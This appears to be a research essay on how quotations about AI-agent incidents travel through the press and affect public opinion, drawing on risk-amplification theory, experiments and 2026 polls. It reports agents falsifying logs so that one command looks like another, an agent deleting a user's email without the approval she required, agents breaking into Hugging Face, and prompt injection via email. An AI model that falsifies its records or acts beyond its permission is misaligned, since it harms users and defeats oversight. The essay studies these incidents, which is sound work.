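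Logs are reliable only if the agent cannot alter them. About 7 percent of the Hugging Face transcripts that METR evaluated contained small-scale falsification, in which an agent had made one command look like another. METR also had so much text to read that it delegated much of the work to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. Reporters who quote from a log should ask who kept it, who selected the excerpt, and whether the agent could write to the file.

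### When the user is the source

In February 2026, the press learned of an agent failure from the person affected, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta. She had asked OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to delete or archive, but to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting messages without her approval. She wrote on X that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer "like I was defusing a bomb".

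Reporters liked the irony of a safety specialist losing control of her own assistant, and Yue's remark about a bomb was easy to quote. She was making fun of herself, though in print the remark could read as terror. She had grown overconfident after the agent worked well on a small test inbox, and she called the episode a "rookie mistake". A news story that quoted the bomb remark without that admission would make the agent seem more frightening, and Yue less responsible, than she had said.

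She also said that her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, replacing earlier parts with a summary to save space, and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. This explanation is more useful than panic because other users can act on it, for instance by refusing an assistant permission to delete anything. But it was her own diagnosis, and a careful reporter would have asked whether she had found it in the logs or inferred it.

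When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If her diagnosis was right, the agent no longer had the instruction when it deleted the emails, and had it again only because she had just repeated it in her question. A headline that quoted only the answer would make the agent seem defiant.

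## From single articles to public opinion

A striking quotation about an AI agent rarely stays in one article. Its effect on public opinion depends on everyone who repeats or responds to it, so researchers can't measure that effect just by testing one story on one group of readers.

### How alarm grows or fades as it spreads

The best-known attempt to describe this process is the social amplification of risk framework. Kasperson and colleagues proposed it in 1988 to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to events that technical experts consider minor. One of their examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner, led to stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power.

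The framework borrows its central idea from communications theory, in which every transmitter changes a message by strengthening some signals, weakening others, and adding or removing material. Kasperson and colleagues use the term "amplification station" for anyone who receives information about a danger and passes it on, including scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends. For a quotation about AI, the stations also include the headline writer and the person who posts a screenshot.

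A station can make a risk seem larger (amplify it) or smaller (attenuate it). Heavy coverage, public disputes between experts, dramatic details and powerful images tend to amplify it. At Three Mile Island, for instance, a report said that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days. People are also more likely to believe a factual statement when several sources repeat it. That is reasonable if each source has checked it, but ten news sites that copy one executive's sentence are relying on one person.

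Attenuation gets less attention than amplification. When Kasperson and colleagues were writing, the public showed little interest in the dangers of radon gas in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt, although scientists had documented all three well.

Amplified fears can also affect people who had no part in the original event, which the framework calls a ripple effect. In the 1980s, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated until they realised that worldwide consumption of the cheese had fallen by over 25 percent, whoever made it. A company whose agent has never harmed anyone could lose customers in the same way after another company's agent makes the news.

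How strongly people react to an event depends partly on what they think it reveals about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A small accident at a nuclear reactor may cause much more lasting alarm than a train crash that kills many people, because people understand trains, while the reactor accident suggests that nobody is in control. Their examples also include officials who resign "in 'conscience'", which the public may take as a sign that managers are hiding the danger.

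In September 2026, a researcher left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) quoted him alongside a new opinion poll. The phrase contains no information about any model, but readers may reasonably give it some weight because he gave up a job over his concerns.

Critics of the framework object that it assumes a true risk, which experts measure and everyone else distorts. Kasperson and colleagues explicitly denied that a true risk exists. They argued that amplification can correct a technical assessment, because experts who count only deaths and damage leave out other real harms, such as lost trust in institutions. But they began by asking why people react so strongly to risks that experts consider minor, which makes the experts' assessment the standard for judging everyone else's. *The social amplification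 of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012), published 24 years later, starts from the same question. The metaphor also suggests a true risk, since an amplifier makes an existing signal louder.

This criticism is especially relevant to AI agents because experts disagree so widely about the chance of a catastrophe. Studying quotations partly avoids this problem. Researchers don't need to know how dangerous agents are to compare OpenAI's statement that its models were "hyperfocused" with later headlines that they "went rogue". If the original statement is on record, researchers can measure how the wording changed at each stage of reporting, even if they can't say whether the changes brought readers closer to the truth.

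### Experts as the source of alarm

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, applied the framework to Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018 to find when and why people began to associate AI with risk. Posts about AI risk were mostly about existential risk, which became a popular theme after the last quarter of 2014. Neri and Cozman attributed this to experts taking public positions rather than to any actual disaster.

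If they are right, AI differs from nuclear power, where a specific accident caused much of the alarm. People formed their idea of AI risk largely from what prominent people said about the future, so a reporter's choice of whom and what to quote may have mattered more than usual.

Twitter users are not a cross-section of the public, however, and many of those posting about AI before 2018 probably worked in technology. The data also end long before AI agents were in wide use. By the summer of 2026, reporters could write about real failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, as well as predictions. Experts still supplied many of the memorable phrases, but readers could now judge some of the danger from reported incidents.

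### What happens when people pass a message on

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, used an experiment similar to the game of telephone to study how a message changes from one person to the next. Observing posts can't show this because nobody controls what people read. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, through the universities of Warwick and Luxembourg and arranged them in 14 chains. Half of the chains dealt with nuclear energy, which people dread, and half with food additives, which worry them less.

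The first person in each chain read four documents, totaling about 1,500 words, that the researchers had balanced between positive and negative statements. That person then wrote a message for the second, who saw only the message and wrote one for the third, and so on. At the sixth position, the chain split into two branches. The sixth person in one branch read only the fifth person's message, while the sixth person in the other also read the four original documents.

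Messages about nuclear energy became more negative as people passed them along a chain, while the trend for messages about food additives was not statistically significant. Overall, 74 percent of statements in the nuclear energy chains were negative, compared with 65 percent in the food additive chains. Jagiello and Hills conclude that dread speeds up amplification, but the difference between the two trends was not significant, which weakens their evidence.

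Participants also rated the danger before and after taking part. Their ratings rose by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale, about equally for both subjects. People who had received more negative messages changed their minds more, while people who already knew the subject changed theirs less.

The result most relevant to journalists is that people who saw the original documents again distorted 20 percent of the statements they passed on, compared with 61 percent among those who saw just the previous message. Yet seeing the documents again did not reliably make people's messages about nuclear energy less negative. They apparently got more of the facts right but still selected the frightening ones. But the groups compared had only seven people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

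When a quotation circulates without its article, everyone who sees it is in the position of the second person in a chain, with only what someone else selected from a longer text. A quotation should survive better than a paraphrase in one respect, since people can copy it exactly or share a screenshot, whereas everyone in the experiment had to write a new message. But exact copying also preserves the first editor's cuts. If a reporter dropped the condition "only if you've given it full access" from an engineer's warning, every accurate copy will lack it too, and each person who shares the warning can add a more alarming comment above it.

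The experiment also suggests that linking to the full interview might correct the record less well than hoped, because people who follow the link may learn what the speaker actually said and still repeat the worst part. Karpathy's excited first post about Moltbook, for example, was easier to pass on than his longer assessment. None of the chains concerned AI. People know less about agents than about nuclear power, which might make them more susceptible, but they have also had less time to form a fixed, fearful view.

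### Experiments with AI risk headlines

Some critics of AI coverage are less concerned about how much people fear AI than about which risks they fear. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". On this view, quotations about extinction distract the public from existing harms, such as biased decisions and faked pornography.

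Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

Participants in three of the groups each saw five headlines with a short opening text. The headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence for one group, covered its immediate harms for another, and described its benefits for the third. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

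The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the increase was 0.31 but was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will appear significant by chance.

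The experiments found no consistent evidence that these headlines reduced concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, the headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing such harms. The best evidence for the critics came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and in the larger third experiment the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

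Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of which headlines they had seen. They expected both kinds of harm to have a similar impact if they happened.

These experiments are good tests of how a headline's subject affects opinion, but they provide little evidence about quotation. The researchers did not compare a quoted warning with a paraphrased one, or a famous speaker with an unknown one. They measured opinions straight after people read the headlines, so nobody knows how much of the change lasted. Readers in early 2024 also had not yet heard about agents breaking into another company's systems.

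The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) accepts that the results count against the idea that individual readers become distracted, but says they do not settle whether talk of extinction affects funding, regulation and the choice of experts. This limit matters because a minister with little time for AI may have to choose between two concerns that a voter can easily hold at once.

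The control group is another weakness. People who see no headlines have not read about extinction, but they also have not just been reminded of AI, and either difference could affect their answers. Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts used a better comparison. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary *WIRED* article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level machines. But with 111 experts and four texts, only about 28 people can have read each, too few to detect anything but a large effect. An experiment on AI agents could use a similar control article with a sample as large as Hoes and Gilardi's, and survey the same readers again a month later.

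### What the polls found in September 2026

Pollsters asked Americans about AI repeatedly in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident and shortly after AI company leaders called for slower development. In the AP-NORC poll of 24–28 September, 64 percent of 2,140 adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

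Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, included one of the few questions specifically about agents. Fifty-two percent of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents harming it. In the same poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that a majority also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

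The Politico poll that Landymore reported surveyed over 2,000 adults. About two thirds thought there was at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 percent were "almost certain" that it could. Only 26 percent thought such warnings from AI leaders were a marketing stunt.

Reports about polls can amplify fears like any other news. Politico's respondents estimated how likely a disaster was, but Landymore's headline said that most Americans were "terrified". Somebody can think a disaster moderately likely without being terrified of it. Pollsters also use the language of the news in their own publications. Quinnipiac's release opened by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

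Reporters also add quotations to the numbers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who imagined "a train of self-driving trucks" running day and night on his interstate. Exemplification theory holds that vivid cases influence people more than statistics. If so, some readers will remember the trucks better than the 64 percent figure.

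#### How wording changes the answer

Polls can seem to contradict each other because they ask different questions. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in its 18–21 September poll. Yet a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found the parties almost identical, with 85 percent of Democrats and 84 percent of Republicans considering AI at least somewhat risky for society. These results can both be right, since members of the two parties may be equally likely to see some risk while Democrats are more likely to see a very serious one.

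Comparing different pollsters over time is even less reliable. In January 2026, 59 percent of respondents to a Fox News poll said AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The figure was 71 percent in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 64 percent in AP-NORC's September poll. These differences are more likely to come from the pollsters' different samples and questions than from concern jumping in the spring and falling after agents attacked Hugging Face.

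Only a series that repeats the same question can show a trend. Several are available. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, asks a similar question but also lets people answer that the good and the harm are equal, which 52 percent did this year. Reuters/Ipsos has asked about AI's impact on society since March 2026, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) tracks emotions such as anger.

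The longest of the five comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) gives the results for 2021 and 2025, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the latest.

| Series | Answer | Earlier results | Latest result |
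|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| Rutgers University | Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
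| Pew | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 50% (June 2025) | About half (published August 2026) |

The Quinnipiac series is the best test of whether the incidents of summer 2026 changed opinion, because it includes polls from a few months before and soon after them. The share of respondents expecting more harm than good barely moved between March and September 2026. It had already risen 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026.

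However, the question is about daily life. Someone who became afraid of escaping agents could still expect AI to be useful at home, so the result does not rule out an increase in that fear. None of the five series includes a question about agents.

The Reuters headline about a "new high" rests on a rise of three points. Each of its polls has a margin of error of about three points, and the margin for the difference between two such polls is larger:

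√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

A change of three points could therefore be due to chance. The Rutgers increase in anger is much larger, but it covers more than a year and a half, during which much else happened.

### Why quotation can't take the credit or the blame

Even if the next round of polls shows a clear rise in fear of AI agents, we can't conclude that the quotations about octopus escape artists and rogue models caused it. The agents really did break into a company, and a careful paraphrase of that fact would worry many people too. Real events, the number of articles about them and the quotations in those articles all increase at the same time, so a poll can't separate their effects.

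Other concerns also affected public opinion. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 percent, a larger increase than in the share who expected harm in daily life. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey in late June, before the Hugging Face incident, 71 percent expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Data centres and electricity bills also became political issues before the midterm elections. A person who told a pollster in September that AI was moving too fast may have been thinking about jobs, data centres or electricity bills.

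Personal experience with AI changed too. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent in the year to March 2026. Use may have fallen more recently. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), the share using AI almost every day fell from 22 percent in February and March to 16 percent in June and July. In the Wisconsin survey, 53 percent said they had personally encountered AI making things up, so they could have learned that AI makes mistakes without reading about it in the press.

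It is hard to tell whether using AI makes people calmer. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 62 percent of people who had seen others use AI but had never used it expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 47 percent of all respondents. This may be because using AI reassures people, or because worried people avoid it. But in the Rutgers survey, worry was almost as common among daily users (48 percent) as among the public as a whole (50 percent).

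In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. If those people were more worried than the rest, the news might have worried them, or they might have followed it because they were already worried.

To isolate the effect of quotation, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after an event, record what they read, and compare readers who saw a quoted warning with similar readers who saw a paraphrase. The coverage of Hugging Face allowed a rough version of this comparison, because some outlets printed "went rogue" and others wrote about "software in testing". But people choose their news outlets, so the two groups would have differed beforehand. Randomly assigning the wording in a laboratory experiment would solve that problem but would leave out the conversations and reposts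 through which a single article shapes public opinion.

### How far one quotation could move a poll

Even without such a study, some arithmetic shows what size of effect is plausible. Suppose 40 percent of adults see an alarming quotation about agents. It moves 5 in every 100 of those readers from "not concerned" to "concerned", and a quarter of them are still concerned a month later, when a pollster calls. All three figures are invented. The effect on the poll is:

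0.40 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.005, or half a percentage point

That is more than a million American adults, but the change is too small for an ordinary poll to detect. AP-NORC's margin of error is almost six times as large. By the rule of thumb for comparing two groups, a pollster would need to survey about 160,000 people before the quotation and another 160,000 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

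Under more generous assumptions, where 80 percent of adults see the quotation, it changes the answers of 10 percent of them, and half of those changes last, the poll shifts by a visible four points. These assumptions might be realistic for a phrase such as "went rogue", which appeared in headlines for weeks, but hardly for one expert's remark at the end of an article.

The duration of the effect is the least certain of the three figures. Hoes and Gilardi found an increase of about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale when participants answered questions immediately after reading five headlines together. A month later, the effect might have disappeared, or repetition in the news might have sustained it. Conversation could also increase the share of people exposed, since those who never saw the article may hear its worst line from a friend, in a more negative form than the original.

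Researchers also can't add up the effects of many quotations. If one alarming quotation raises the share of readers who are concerned by half a percentage point, fifty would not raise it by 25 points, because many of the same readers would see them all, and a reader who is already concerned can't become concerned again. Reassuring quotations would also move some people the other way. The combined effect of a year's coverage could still be large, but nobody could calculate it from an experiment on a single article.

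### Too worried, too calm, or worried about the wrong harms

Nobody can say that the public worries too much about extinction without a better estimate of the risk to compare with theirs. Two thirds of Politico's respondents saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, but "moderate" doesn't correspond to a fixed probability. Many AI researchers also put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10 percent or more, which some people would call moderate. There is therefore little evidence that press quotations have frightened the public out of proportion to expert opinion, although a headline that describes belief in a moderate chance as terror certainly exaggerates what the public said.

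There is less support for the charge that quotations about extinction have displaced concern for present harms. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this, and Quinnipiac's respondents still worried more about people misusing AI than about agents acting on their own, even after a summer of headlines about rogue models.

The public may well be too calm about ordinary accidents with agents. Kasperson and colleagues' examples of neglected dangers include smoking and driving without a seat belt, which are voluntary, everyday risks that seldom make dramatic news. Giving an agent access to an email account is similar. Nothing happens when it goes well, and the usual failure is a lost file or a wrong payment that no reporter hears about. In the Wisconsin survey, 74 percent knew that an AI could be wrong even when it gave a definitive answer, but that doesn't show they knew an agent can follow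 instructions in a stranger's email.

Press quotation probably contributes to this gap, because talk of extinction or a funny story about disaster is more quotable than an explanation of which permissions to switch off. The polls can't confirm this, since their most widely reported questions are about survival, jobs and the pace of development. Even Quinnipiac's question about agents makes people choose between humans who misuse AI and agents that act autonomously. A prompt injection involves both, because a criminal writes the instructions and somebody else's agent carries them out.
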